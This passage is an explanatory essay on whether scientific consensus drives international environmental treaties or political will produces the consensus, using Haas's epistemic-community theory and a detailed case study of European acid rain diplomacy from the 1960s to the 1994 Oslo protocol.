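# Whether scientific consensus causes international regimes or regimes create the consensus

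## The two causal claims and how to test them

Since the 1970s governments have negotiated treaties on acid rain, the ozone layer, the Mediterranean Sea, the climate and many other environmental issues. Histories of these treaties usually begin with scientists noticing a problem, agreeing on its causes and warning governments, which then negotiate. The same events can also be told with governments acting first. Governments paid for much of the research and appointed many of the scientists to the committees that summarised it. Sometimes they knew before the committees met that they wanted a treaty, or wanted to delay one.

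Political scientists have argued for more than thirty years over whether scientific agreement produced the treaties or the politics of the treaties produced the agreement. The answer affects how anyone who hopes that states will cooperate on a new danger, such as the risks of artificial intelligence, should divide their effort between building scientific agreement and finding governments that already want rules.

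### Regimes, consensus and assessments

In international relations, a *regime* is the set of agreed principles, rules and procedures by which states govern one issue. It usually centres on a treaty, supported by meetings, reporting duties and a secretariat. *Regime formation* is the process of negotiating and adopting these arrangements, which often takes years and several texts. States may begin with a *framework convention*, a treaty that sets aims and procedures, and leave binding cuts to later agreements under it, called *protocols*. This staging matters to any causal argument because a finding published after the convention but before a protocol may well have caused the protocol but cannot have caused the convention.

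*Scientific consensus* is broad agreement among the researchers competent on a question, whether or not an official body has declared it. A *consensus statement* is an official body's written declaration of what scientists agree on, and it can overstate or understate their agreement. Consensus is also about a particular proposition. Researchers may agree that a pollutant crosses borders but disagree about how much damage it does in the receiving country, so the claim that "scientists agreed by 1980" is incomplete unless it includes what they agreed on.

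A *scientific assessment* is an organised review of existing research, written for decision-makers. Assessors read, weigh and summarise studies, and mostly run no new experiments. In some assessments, the experts serve in a personal capacity. Other assessments belong to an *intergovernmental body*, whose members are states. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments created in 1988.

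### Haas's account: experts teach states their interests

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the science-first claim its standard form in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas 1992), which introduced a collection of case studies on epistemic communities. He defined an *epistemic community* as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", whose members can claim authority on policy in that domain. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests for deciding which knowledge is valid, and a policy aim to which they apply their skills.

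The definition of an epistemic community excludes some groups that may seem to fit it. Economists share a profession and methods but not a political purpose, though a school within the profession, such as the followers of Keynes, might qualify. Interest groups share a purpose but not an understanding of causes. Haas argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if they met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the politics of whaling, he distinguishes between whale biologists, managers of the whaling industry and environmental campaigners, and counts only the biologists as an epistemic community.

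His mechanism starts from uncertainty about how a physical or social process works and what will happen if ministers interfere with it. Ministers have political rules of thumb for guessing at other governments' intentions, but none for judging a suspected threat to the ozone layer. The success of any policy may also depend on what other states do.

Officials often fail to notice how little they understand, so uncertainty alone does not lead them to consult experts. Often they do so only after a shock such as a crisis or a failed policy, though a scientific publication can also be the shock. Once officials ask, the experts explain what causes what, how the problem connects with others, and who stands to gain or lose. The theory depends on this step, because a government may learn from the explanation that it has an interest it did not know about, or that an interest it had long defended was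 a mistake. The experts can name the interest outright or describe the problem so that officials draw the conclusion themselves. They also rule out options that would not work.

The experts then acquire positions in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their view of the problem becomes part of routine business. Officials in one state press this view on officials in others, policies converge, and coordination becomes possible. In *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, the closing article of the same collection, Adler and Haas (1992) add that the experts' influence lasts mainly through the institutions they help to create. So cooperation can continue after the balance of power under which it began has changed.

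*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) describes an early example. For much of the nineteenth century, scientists disagreed about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera. They settled the question in the late 1890s, and governments could then enact international sanitary guidelines for the first time.

Haas studies the influence of consensual knowledge, meaning what a competent group accepts at a given time, whether or not it is true. His theory also allows for a consensus against a treaty. On international agreements to manage commodity trade, he reports that new knowledge led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed. This case supports his theory more than another success would, because it suggests that what the experts believed affected the outcome. He also accepts that power limits what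 experts can do, and he includes a study by John Ikenberry of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in which experts could reach agreement only in areas away from the main political fights.

Researchers have cited the theory far more than they have tested it. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cite Haas's article. Few of them checked whether the experts shared the four elements, and most used "epistemic community" for any group of experts who give advice. Dunlop also regards Haas's best-known case, Mediterranean pollution, as an extreme example of what experts can achieve and so a poor standard for judging typical cases.

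### The reverse claim: governments assemble the experts they need

*Reverse causation* is the possibility that the supposed effect produced the supposed cause. Here, it would mean that political will produced the scientific consensus. In the crude version of this claim, governments pay scientists for the answers they want, but the serious version doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

Suppose a government wants a treaty. A report by respected scientists gives it arguments to use with reluctant partners abroad and political protection against objectors at home. The government decides which question the scientists will answer, which disciplines get funding, who sits on the panel and when it meets. If it picks people whose published views it already knows, the panel will reach the expected conclusion even if every member reports exactly what he or she believes. A government that wants delay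 can use the same tools. It can ask a question that will take ten years to answer, or appoint members who set a high standard of proof, and then decline to act until they finish.

Haas's own article contains most of the elements of the claim that regimes create consensus. He writes that some decision-makers seek advice to legitimise a policy they want for political ends. The experts then work out details and build support, and can take some of the blame if the policy fails. Other decision-makers use the information to justify waiting and watching until responsibility falls to somebody else.

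Dunlop distinguishes two kinds of community. An "evolutionary" community forms among researchers and enters politics when officials ask for advice. A "governmental" community consists of members whom decision-makers picked to justify a decision they had already made. Her examples of the second kind include the Delors Committee, which supplied the technical means for a European monetary union that political leaders already wanted, and the economists in Ikenberry's study, whom governments brought together to ease a move away from unregulated free trade. In one of the theory's best-known cases, Emanuel Adler credited a community of American arms-control experts with the ideas behind the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, but Cross notes that the US government had selected those experts.

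Haas and Cross both respond to the argument from selection. Haas observes that experts whom politicians call in for tactical reasons sometimes impose their own views and move policy towards goals the politicians never had in mind. Cross goes further and argues that a group's origin has little bearing on how it behaves once it has formed. She may well be right about behaviour, but that does not answer the argument, because a government can set up a panel and choose members whose verdict it can predict, even if they deliberate with complete independence.

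Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, who wrote on the politics of climate research in 1994, argued that research bodies also have a stake in how governments see a problem, because their funding depends on it. A laboratory's budget benefits when a problem worries ministers and still needs study. If she is right, scientists will press for concern and for more research, but will be less eager for a settlement that closes the question. Her argument gives no particular reason to expect a treaty. Steven Bernstein, another critic, complained that Haas's model leaves out both the experts' own interests and the rivalry between groups of experts, according to Hughes's (2024) review of the debate in *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*.

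Peter Newell's objection, which Hughes also reports, is less sweeping and harder to answer. On Haas's account, scientists educate policymakers. Newell concluded that influence runs both ways, because he found that politics also affects science through self-censorship and the selection of knowledge when authors compile climate assessments. Haas came to hold a similar view of the IPCC, which he regards as an attempt by governments to regain control over scientists who had pushed the climate too quickly up the agenda. But if governments felt a need to regain control, the scientists must already have had some influence.

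The reverse claim also has a weak point. Treaties need many governments, and a government that wants a treaty can choose its own scientists but usually not those of the states that are resisting. Selection by the leading state explains why its own experts agree with it, but it explains much less well why experts in the reluctant states would reach the same conclusion. They may not. Dunlop describes opposing expert communities in Europe and the United States that interpreted the same evidence on growth hormones for livestock differently, and each side used its experts to justify its own policy.

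### Co-production, and whether evidence could refute it

Sheila Jasanoff rejects the choice between the two claims. She works in science and technology studies, which examines how scientists work and how their results gain authority. She uses the term *co-production* for the view that people make scientific knowledge and political order together, so neither comes first. In Hughes's summary, the resources people use to bring a new natural phenomenon into view often exist before anyone discovers it. Institutions provide many of these resources, including preferred kinds of expertise and accepted ways of handling dissent.

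Clark Miller applied the idea to climate. He argues that up to the early 1960s, scientists used "climate" to mean the long-term weather of a place or region. By the late 1980s they meant a single global system, largely because they had learned to simulate the circulation of the whole atmosphere on computers. This change made climate a suitable problem for the international organisations that would deal with it, since they had a role in global matters but not in the climate of a single region. The IPCC then reinforced the global picture.

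No evidence could refute the co-production thesis in its general form. If scientists agreed before any government acted, a defender can point to the older institutions that trained and equipped them, and if governments acted first, the defender can point to the older science that had described the problem. Its users call co-production an idiom, which seems the right word. Historians can use it to decide where to look, but it is not a rival to the other two claims as an explanation of why one treaty exists and another does not.

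Particular versions can be proved wrong, though. Miller's argument implies that states would struggle to build an international regime around a problem that scientists still described as local, so a regime of that kind would count against him. His case for influence in both directions would also be weaker if modellers turned to global models only because the physics required it and computers had become fast enough. A historian can also break "together" into dated steps. For example, governments pay for measurements, surprising results sway a government, and that government pays for more measurements. Each step has a causal direction that records can confirm or contradict. The European programme for monitoring air pollution is an obvious place to look for such a loop, because governments created it before they had agreed to cut emissions.

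The two camps disagree less about the social character of science than their polemics suggest. Haas said in his 1992 article that technical advice reflects some social conditioning, but he denied that all advice carries the same conditioning or that the distortion must last. In a later exchange on science and policy, he accepted that expert consensus is always partial and temporary and may owe something to factors outside science. The camps still dispute whether social conditioning determines what experts conclude, and that has to be examined case by case.

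### Four things that "manufacturing" a consensus can mean

Critics of environmental treaties sometimes call the science behind them "manufactured." The word can refer to any of four activities, which have very different implications for whether scientific consensus causes regimes or regimes create the consensus.

Research that a government pays for can find something true. Suppose a ministry suspects a neighbour's factories of poisoning its lakes and pays for a network of measuring stations, which show that it was right. Without the money the consensus would have come later or not at all, so political will is one of its causes. But the finding is still true and can change the neighbour's mind. Here the reverse claim describes how political will led to the consensus, and the science-first claim describes how the consensus can then influence the neighbour. If funding distorts the science, it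 does so through the choice of questions, because researchers can't form a consensus on a pollutant that nobody has measured. Haas acknowledges that funding agencies' leanings and career prospects steer researchers towards some topics and away from others.

Certifying an existing agreement is a different activity, in which an official committee declares what most researchers already believe. This adds no knowledge, but it may add considerable political force, because a minister can no longer claim that scientists are divided. The declaration can also exaggerate how united they are. Demortain (2017), in *Experts and the production of international policy knowledge*, suspects that the "community" in an epistemic community often results from this sort of effort, in which experts present themselves as one body to strengthen their authority, and that scholars then mistake the presentation for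 the cause of the policy.

Delegates may also bargain over the wording of a consensus statement. This changes the text that governments receive, but not what the researchers believe. Newell's evidence of self-censorship and selection concerns how these statements are written. Bargaining can make a statement weaker than the science as easily as stronger, so showing that diplomats altered a sentence does not prove that they inflated it.

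Only one of the four, creating an agreement that the evidence does not support, discredits the underlying science. Haas gives the example of Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist whose rejection of genetics became official doctrine with state backing. Such an agreement is recognisable because it extends only as far as the sponsor's power and collapses when the pressure ends. Milder cases are harder to spot. Demortain points to regulators who end a scientific controversy with a pragmatic decision and then present that decision as purely scientific.

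### How consensus and treaties can go together without either causing the other

Both causal claims could be false of the same case, because something else may produce both the consensus and the treaty. The resulting pattern can misleadingly suggest that one caused the other.

Suppose there are 100 environmental issues. On 50 of them, an influential government is concerned, so it funds research and presses for a treaty. On the other 50, no government cares much. Researchers reach consensus on 80% of the issues in the first group and 20% in the second, and states conclude treaties at the same rates. Within each group the two outcomes are independent, so a treaty is equally likely whether or not researchers agree. The first group therefore has 50 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32 issues with both consensus and a treaty, and the other counts are calculated the same way.

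| | Consensus and treaty | Consensus only | Treaty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 issues with a concerned government | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 50 issues without one | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| All 100 issues | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 |

In this invented example, scientific consensus has no effect on whether a treaty follows. Researchers reached consensus on 50 issues, and treaties followed on 34 of them (68%). Treaties also followed on 16 of the 50 issues without consensus (32%). A scholar who compared only these percentages would wrongly conclude that consensus more than doubles the chance of a treaty. The gap disappears once the scholar sorts the issues by whether a government was concerned about them. When a government was concerned, treaties followed on 32 of 40 issues with consensus and 8 of 10 without, which is 80% in both cases. When no government was concerned, the share was 20% with or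 without consensus.

Sorting works that neatly only if the scholar can tell which governments were concerned. Suppose the scholar misjudges one issue in five, at random, in each group. Among the 50 issues now labelled "concerned", treaties follow about 76% of those with consensus and 50% of those without. A gap of about 26 percentage points remains after the correction, and all of it is spurious. In real studies, scholars have to infer concern from speeches, budgets and memoirs, and an error rate of one in five would be quite good.

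A worse difficulty is that exactly the same table would result if Haas were right. Suppose researchers reach consensus on 50 issues for their own reasons. Consensus then arouses a government's concern on 80% of those issues, while concern arises on only 20% of the rest. Treaties follow on 80% of the issues that concern governments and 20% of the others. Here consensus raises the chance of a treaty from 32% to 68% by creating concern. A scholar who sorted the issues by concern would find no remaining difference in treaty rates between issues with and without consensus, and would wrongly conclude that consensus had no effect.

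Researchers cannot distinguish these two possibilities by any statistical analysis of the table. They would have to look at when the concern began, what prompted it, and what governments did when they disliked the findings.

### The four tests

An analyst can get that information by asking four questions. Which came first, the consensus or the regime? Who chose the scientists and paid for them? Which governments changed their position because of the findings? Did the findings ever go against the sponsors? No question settles a case alone, and some are much more useful than others.

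Testing *order in time* requires at least three dates: when researchers agreed on a stated proposition, when some government first wanted action, and when states adopted the rule. A consensus that formed after a treaty did not cause that treaty, though a partial agreement or a plausible warning may have helped. But a consensus that formed before a treaty is only weak evidence of causation. If researchers in the invented world where consensus has no effect always finished two years before the diplomats, consensus would precede every treaty it accompanied without causing any of them. Governments that plan to negotiate also tend to order the research first. Dunlop warns that a study that starts when experts enter politics with a settled view may miss an earlier period in which they adjusted that view to gain access to decision-makers.

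*Sponsorship* has to be checked at each stage, because the state that pays for the measurements, the agency that picks the panel and the delegates who approve its report may all be different. Identifying them shows who had the opportunity, and sometimes the motive, to influence the result, but not whether anybody did. States pay for most large-scale monitoring of air and sea, so dismissing all state-funded findings would exclude nearly everything, including findings that embarrassed the states concerned. The test becomes informative when sponsors differ. If scientists paid by a polluting country and scientists paid by its victim reach the same conclusion, selection by either government is a poor explanation of their agreement.

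*Change of position* is most relevant to the science-first claim, since Haas's mechanism requires that states learn something about their interests. The best evidence is a government that opposed a rule, received a finding and then supported the rule, with internal papers that link the finding to the change. The evidence is stronger if the finding can be used to predict which governments will change sides. When new measurements show damage in one reluctant country and none in another, and only the damaged country changes sides, it is hard to explain the change without the finding. Haas similarly advises researchers to trace what the experts did and whom they reached, look for credible outcomes that the experts' influence ruled out, consider rival explanations, and compare countries and periods in which the experts were active with those in which they were not.

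A government's change of position can still be misleading. An election, a cheaper substitute for the banned product or pressure from an ally may have caused it, with the science serving as a respectable public reason. Dunlop distinguishes five ways in which officials may take up expert advice: they may revise their beliefs in light of evidence, absorb new norms through persuasion, calculate that the advice serves them, borrow its authority, or follow it out of habit. Only the first two fit Haas's account, but all five can lead to the same vote. The test also misses effects that do not change any government's position. For example, a finding may determine which substances the treaty covers or keep a supporter from giving up.

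*Independence of findings* guards against the suspicion that scientists produced the conclusions their sponsor wanted. Scientists do sometimes reach conclusions unwelcome to the people they answer to. Haas cites corporate atmospheric scientists who held to their conclusions against their company's immediate economic interest, and C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, who personally opposed abortion but refused under political pressure to oppose it on medical grounds. Such a finding is strong evidence that the sponsor did not dictate the answer, but it does not show that the science influenced the sponsor, who may have ignored it. Without such a finding, the evidence is ambiguous, because the sponsor may have controlled the scientists or may have suspected the truth from the start, like the ministry with the poisoned lakes.

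Independence and change of position are therefore much stronger evidence together than apart. If a government funds research hoping for one answer, gets another, and then reverses its policy before any rule exists, that provides nearly all the evidence needed to show that scientific consensus caused the regime. The claim that the regime created the consensus is strongest where one government wanted the rule before the research began and chose the researchers, the findings never displeased it, and no other government changed its position because of them.

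## Acid rain in Europe: who built the monitoring and what it changed

Eleven Western European countries began measuring acid rain together in 1972, and in 1977 governments extended the monitoring to Eastern Europe. They signed a treaty on acid rain in 1979, agreed in 1984 to share the cost of the monitoring, and in 1985 first accepted a binding obligation to cut emissions. The science came before the rules, as Haas's account requires, but governments had set up much of that science, and some already wanted rules when they did.

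Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from burning coal and oil, turn into acids in the air. Lime-rich soils neutralise the acid, but in thin soils over hard rock, as in much of Scandinavia, it washes aluminium into lakes and rivers and kills fish.

### From a crop study to the Stockholm conference

The first measurements were made for agricultural research and had no connection to pollution politics. In 1947 the Swedish scientist Hans Egnér set up a network of stations to find out how far substances falling from the air fertilise crops, and in 1954 he and his colleagues extended it across Europe. Another Swede, Svante Odén, began a similar network for Scandinavian lakes and rivers in 1961. Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues recount in *Acid rain and air pollution* (2019) that Odén used both sets of data to show that rain and surface water were becoming more acid,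 and that he linked the change to Europe's growing sulphur emissions. He announced his findings in a newspaper article in October 1967 and published the full evidence in 1968.

No government had ordered this result, so reverse causation cannot explain it. It was also not entirely new. The English chemist Robert Angus Smith had described acid rain around Manchester in 1852. In 1927 the Norwegian professor Knut Dahl suggested that acid water was killing fish, and between 1955 and 1963 Eville Gorham worked out many of the ecological effects in England and Canada. Gorham said a "thundering silence" greeted his work. Odén, by contrast, wrote for the public, and his government responded at once.

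Within weeks the Swedish minister of industry raised the matter at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mainly Western industrial states, but nothing happened. A Swedish official, Göran Persson, then tried the OECD's air pollution committee, where most members thought sulphur dioxide was a local nuisance that taller chimneys would solve. He was losing the argument until he pointed out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents. The committee then agreed the question deserved study.

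Sweden was also preparing to host the 1972 United Nations Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm, and its government commissioned a case study on acid rain for the conference. Bert Bolin, a meteorologist who later became the first chair of the IPCC, led a group of eight that included Odén. According to IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute's *Acid Rain* (2018), a report on a symposium of people who took part in these events, the group estimated how much of Sweden's sulphur came from abroad. The group attributed 600 to 800 deaths a year in Sweden to sulphur emissions, and predicted that half the country's lakes and rivers would reach a critical level of acidity within 50 years if emissions kept rising as they had.

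This study is weak evidence of a consensus, because the government that wanted action chose and paid its authors. It did bring acid rain to other states' attention, and the conference cited it in its final report. The conference also adopted Principle 21, which requires states to ensure that activities on their territory do not damage the environment of other states. To invoke that principle over acid rain, a state had to show which country's sulphur was falling on it.

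### The OECD programme and the Norwegian fish

The Nordic countries got the OECD to measure how far sulphur pollution travelled. Nordic scientists planned the programme from 1970, and the Norwegian Institute for Air Research (NILU) coordinated it. Eleven Western European countries took part, most of them not Nordic. They compiled emission figures, measured sulphur in air and rain between 1972 and 1975, and modelled its movement. The programme's 1977 report concluded that "sulphur compounds do travel long distances in the atmosphere" and that foreign emissions measurably affected the air of every European country.

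NILU's own account, *Long-range transport of air pollutants*, says that the idea that one country's industry could pollute another was contentious, and that researchers who claimed it had to prove it. The programme largely proved it. Doubts about the amounts persisted, but the view that sulphur crosses borders no longer depended on Swedish scientists alone.

Agreement on the damage took longer. In 1972 two Norwegian research councils, one for industry and one for agriculture, began funding a programme on the effects of air pollution. The environment ministry offered to add money if the researchers also investigated the decline in freshwater fish, and the programme became "Acid precipitation – effects on forest and fish". This was ordinary sponsorship of research on a problem that concerned the ministry.

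Several professors at the University of Oslo, most prominently the geologist Ivan Rosenqvist, attacked the first results, which suggested damage to both forests and fish. Representatives of foreign governments took up the criticism at a conference in 1976. The environment minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, appointed a new chair of the steering committee and let him reorganise the work as he saw fit. In 1980 the programme reported that sulphur from distant sources had acidified waters in southern Norway and killed salmon and trout, but that it had found no effect on forest growth.

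The result on forests matters for the independence test. Norway had accused its neighbours of poisoning its environment, and dying forests would have strengthened its case considerably, but its own researchers dropped that part of the accusation.

### How a transport table assigns blame

A rain gauge in Norway can measure sulphur but cannot identify the country that emitted it. The treaty that followed in 1979 defines long-range pollution as pollution that travels so far that it is "not generally possible to distinguish the contribution of individual emission sources" (quoted in the legal study *1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*). Scientists need a model to attribute the sulphur to whole countries.

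*Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime* (Di Primio, 1996) describes how modellers trace sulphur from one country to another. They place each country's reported emissions on a map grid and use weather records to follow masses of air across it. The air picks up sulphur dioxide over power stations and factories, some of the gas changes chemically, and part of the sulphur reaches the ground in rain or as dry deposition. The modellers add up a year of these journeys to estimate how much of each country's sulphur fell on every other country, then compare the calculated totals with gauge measurements.

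Suppose one country, Southland, has heavy industry and another, Northland, lies downwind of it. The figures are invented and are in thousands of tonnes of sulphur a year.

| Emitted by | Falls on Southland | Falls on Northland | Falls at sea or elsewhere | Total emitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southland | 400 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Northland | 5 | 50 | 45 | 100 |
| Total received | 405 | 150 | | |

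Two thirds of Northland's sulphur comes from Southland. If Northland shut down all its chimneys, it would still receive 100. With the table, Northland can name the state the sulphur comes from and the amount, and ask under Principle 21 what that state intends to do, whereas before it could only complain that its fish were dying. The scientists called such tables "blame matrices".

Southland can still dispute the model, point to Northland's own 50, or deny that the sulphur does any harm, since the table doesn't show whether it does. The gauges also check only the totals in the bottom row, not the split between countries. If Southland reported half its real emissions, the model would predict 100 for Northland where the gauges found 150. Someone would notice the error but couldn't tell from the gauges whose figures were wrong.

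In the table, Southland also has a reason to stay out of any treaty, because it receives almost no pollution from Northland and would pay for its own cuts while gaining very little from its neighbour's. Haas expects governments to learn their interests from experts, and here an exporter would learn that it had no environmental interest in a treaty. Britain was in roughly this position. *Acid Lessons* (Wettestad 1996), a review of research on the regime, reports that other countries caused only about 10% of the acidity in British rain. West Germany imported about as much pollution as it exported.

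### Détente, the 1979 convention and who paid for monitoring

The Nordic governments had their finding in 1977, but the large emitters still opposed cuts. A treaty became possible because the Soviet Union wanted an East-West agreement. During the détente of the mid-1970s, the two blocs were looking for areas of cooperation, including the environment. Western governments were sceptical. Brundtland went to Moscow to talk with the Soviet representative, Valentin Sokolovski, and helped narrow the differences between the two sides. Jan Thompson, a Norwegian participant, recalled that no other Eastern country would have joined without the Soviet Union. The chapter *Combatting "Acid Rain"* calls the resulting alliance between the Nordic countries and Moscow unexpected. The parties negotiated in the UN Economic Commission for Europe, to which both blocs belonged.

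Moscow wanted an agreement regardless of the state of Norwegian lakes, so détente contributed to the treaty independently of scientific consensus. Détente probably explains why negotiations began when they did and covered the whole continent, but not why they concerned airborne sulphur, which the Nordic countries had been pressing other governments to address since 1967. The OECD findings also gave Western governments a reason to want the East included, because they showed that Western Europe received a good deal of Eastern pollution.

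Governments were still deciding whether to have a treaty when they extended the OECD's measurements eastwards in 1977 through the new European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP). NILU coordinated the chemical measurements, and centres in Oslo and Moscow ran the models. EMEP's stated main objective is to give governments scientific information to support protocols on emission cuts, so its creators evidently expected negotiations to follow.

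In November 1979, 32 countries and the European Community signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution (LRTAP), a weak framework convention. Parties would "endeavour to limit" air pollution and reduce it gradually "as far as possible". Britain and West Germany had resisted anything more specific. The parties made firmer commitments on research, monitoring and the exchange of information.

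The first protocol under the convention, in 1984, divided the cost of the EMEP centres among the parties, while each country remained responsible for its own measurements. Governments that wanted cuts could support the protocol because they needed the tables, and those that did not could support it because they could point to the research as their response. Sprinz and Wahl write in *Reversing Course* that West Germany had no national target for sulphur in the 1970s and pursued a policy of "more research".

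From 1985 the parties also set up joint programmes to study damage to forests, waters and materials. Grennfelt and colleagues note that these programmes never had funding as stable as EMEP's and lacked resources for standardising methods and sharing data. The regime therefore funded research on where sulphur went more securely than research on the damage it did, although by then governments disagreed mainly about the damage.

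EMEP's independence also has limits. Di Primio points out that its centres are national laboratories and that no international body checks governments' emission reports at the source. Still, the model and the measurements agreed reasonably well on annual averages, and the parties accepted the tables as a basis for discussing cuts. That acceptance mattered a great deal in negotiations, and it came about largely because governments had built the programme together.

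### West Germany's reversal

West Germany is the most important case for the change-of-position test. It was among the strongest opponents of sulphur cuts until 1982, but by June 1983 it supported the Nordic demand for a 30% reduction.

The government in Bonn dropped its opposition to emission cuts because of damage to Germany's own forests, not because of the shared European findings. It had the OECD report from 1977 and the Norwegian results from 1980 but still opposed cuts. Sprinz and Wahl conclude that Scandinavian warnings had no impact on German policy.

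In 1979 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich and his colleagues published research linking sulphur emissions to the death of trees. The government's environmental advisers warned in 1981 that even low concentrations of sulphur dioxide could harm vegetation. That November the magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a three-part series on dying forests, and *Waldsterben*, forest death, became a national preoccupation. In 1982 the federal and state governments reported that 7.7% of the forest was damaged. In the 1984 survey, 17% was at least moderately damaged, and about half had at least slight damage.

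The government responded in 1983 with an ordinance on large combustion plants, which covered some 1,500 installations and aimed to halve their emissions by 1993. By 1986 West German sulphur emissions were more than 30% below the 1980 level. The country had therefore decided on its cuts, and begun to make them, before it agreed to any international obligation, so the 1985 protocol can't have caused them.

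The West German government changed its position because of a finding about forest damage that had no scientific consensus behind it. This was the most doubtful claim in the debate, and the government had ignored better-established ones for years. Wettestad, drawing on a study by Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen and Jim Skea, reports that German scientists knew the early forest surveys lacked scientific validity, but they supported precaution and did not oppose the new controls. Between 1982 and 1988 a federal research programme spent about 250 million marks on some 660 projects, and researchers concluded that air pollution was only one of many causes of forest decline. Norwegian researchers had looked for effects on forests and found none.

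Domestic politics helps to explain why. The Green Party was winning seats and threatening the established parties, and Sprinz and Wahl rate its influence on acid rain policy as extremely high. Bavaria, where forest damage seemed worst, was the base of the conservative Christian Social Union, which took over the responsible ministry in 1982. The power companies had money and no large investments planned, so they could not easily claim hardship. The change of government is not a sufficient explanation, because the old coalition of Social Democrats and Free Democrats had already proposed the ordinance in 1981. The new coalition, led by Christian Democrats, adopted a stricter version.

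The Greens seem unlikely to have forced the reversal without the forest reports, which gave them the issue and brought conservative foresters and hunters to their side. But without electoral competition, the government might have kept commissioning research. Comparison with Britain does not help separate the two causes, because Britain had neither a forest scare nor a strong green party.

The shared science mattered more at the next stage. About half of West Germany's pollution came from abroad, so national law alone could not protect its forests. It had also committed its own industry to spending around 21 billion marks, and wanted its neighbours to impose similar costs on theirs. In March 1984 it joined the Nordic countries, Austria, Switzerland, France and Canada in the "30% club". Several Eastern European states made the same promise at a conference in Munich later that year. The club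 then had enough members to turn its promise into a protocol, which 21 countries signed in Helsinki in July 1985.

### Britain's later and smaller reversal

Britain, Western Europe's largest emitter of sulphur, refused to sign the agreement to cut emissions by 30%. The state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) burned most of the country's coal, and it estimated that a 30% cut, with scrubbers on two power stations, would cost £2 billion and raise electricity prices by 10%. It also paid for almost half of British research on acid rain in the early 1980s. At a decisive meeting in 1984, the Department of the Environment argued for joining the 30% club but lost to the CEGB, which cited scientific uncertainty.

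British scientists had not accepted the Norwegian results either. When the Norwegians presented them at the Royal Society in 1980, a senior fellow replied that "every important result obtained by a non-British scientist must be confirmed". The British coal and electricity industries then paid for the Surface Waters Acidification Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990 under the scientific academies of Britain, Norway and Sweden. The programme added much detail but did not overturn the main Norwegian conclusions.

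In 1986, with the programme under way, the CEGB announced that it would fit scrubbers to three power stations. Its chairman, Lord Marshall, had visited Scandinavia that year, and Wettestad cites claims that the visit and the programme's first results influenced the decision. In 1988 Britain went further and accepted a European Community directive requiring it to cut sulphur emissions from existing large plants by 60% by 2003.

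In the acid rain story, the first step comes closest to the combination of evidence that would best support Haas. The polluter paid for research that confirmed the victim's complaint, and then changed its plans. But the change was modest, and it came after the protocol, so it cannot have helped to form the rule. There is also little evidence about the polluter's motive, and there are rival explanations.

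Levy (1993), in *European acid rain*, argued that the regime's procedures changed how states saw their interests. His subtitle, "the power of tote-board diplomacy", refers to the boards that display running totals to a crowd. A protocol with a single figure works similarly because anyone can see which governments have promised 30% and which have not, and staying off the list becomes embarrassing even for a country that suffers little from acid rain. As Wettestad reports the argument, Levy thought it highly unlikely that Britain would have adopted its sulphur measures without the protocol, which became a landmark in the domestic debate. To dispute this, a critic would have to show that Norwegian and Swedish pressure alone would have been enough.

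If Levy is right, Britain learned something about its interests, though more about its reputation than its lakes. The regime would then have changed the state, which reverses the causal direction Haas proposes. Boehmer-Christiansen and Skea disagree with Levy about which regime it was. They credit West Germany and the European Community, whose members wanted everyone to bear similar costs, and note that Scandinavia had less success despite conclusive evidence of damage.

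The CEGB's announcement came a year after the protocol, but the Community had been negotiating its directive since 1984, so the timing does not show which of them prompted it. The protocol and the Scandinavian research may well explain the three power stations, but the Community seems to have brought about the much larger commitment of 1988. Levy himself emphasised German pressure in explaining the period from 1988.

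British sulphur emissions in 1993 were 37% below their 1980 level, enough to satisfy the protocol Britain had refused to sign. Recession and a move away from coal seem to account for much of the fall, because work on fitting scrubbers began only in the early 1990s.

### The 30% figure and the critical loads of 1994

The Nordic countries were asking for a 30% cut in sulphur emissions before West Germany changed sides, and they repeated the request in June 1983. Sprinz and Wahl describe the figure as a Nordic demand, and Grennfelt and colleagues describe it as the ambition of a club of willing states. Science supported a cut, but probably not this specific figure. It is hard to see what scientific calculation could have produced it, because a uniform percentage ignores where a country's sulphur falls and how much acid the ground there can neutralise, which were what mattered for fish.

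The 30% target was well chosen politically. It was easy to remember and to check, and many governments could meet it with policies they already had. By 1993 the signatories had cut their sulphur emissions by about 48% overall. Some signatures meant little at the time. The Czech scientist Bedřich Moldan recalled that a 30% cut was clearly impossible for Czechoslovakia when it signed.

The second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, used a different method, based on *critical loads*. Patt, in *Transboundary air pollution*, describes a critical load as the amount of sulphur deposition below which there is essentially no observable environmental impact, an amount that varies with soil and rock. Negotiators set out to close at least half the gap between actual deposition and the critical loads, and a computer model at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna searched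 for the cheapest combination of national cuts.

In the example of the two invented countries, suppose Northland's thin soils can tolerate 60 thousand tonnes of deposition and Southland's limestone 450. Southland receives 405, which is within its limit, while Northland receives 150, which is 90 over. If both countries cut emissions by 30%, total emissions fall by 330 thousand tonnes and deposition in Northland falls to 105, leaving it 45 over. Northland's deposition would also fall to 105 if Northland cut 80 thousand tonnes and Southland 50, a total of only 130, because half of Northland's emissions fall within its own borders and only a tenth of Southland's reach Northland.

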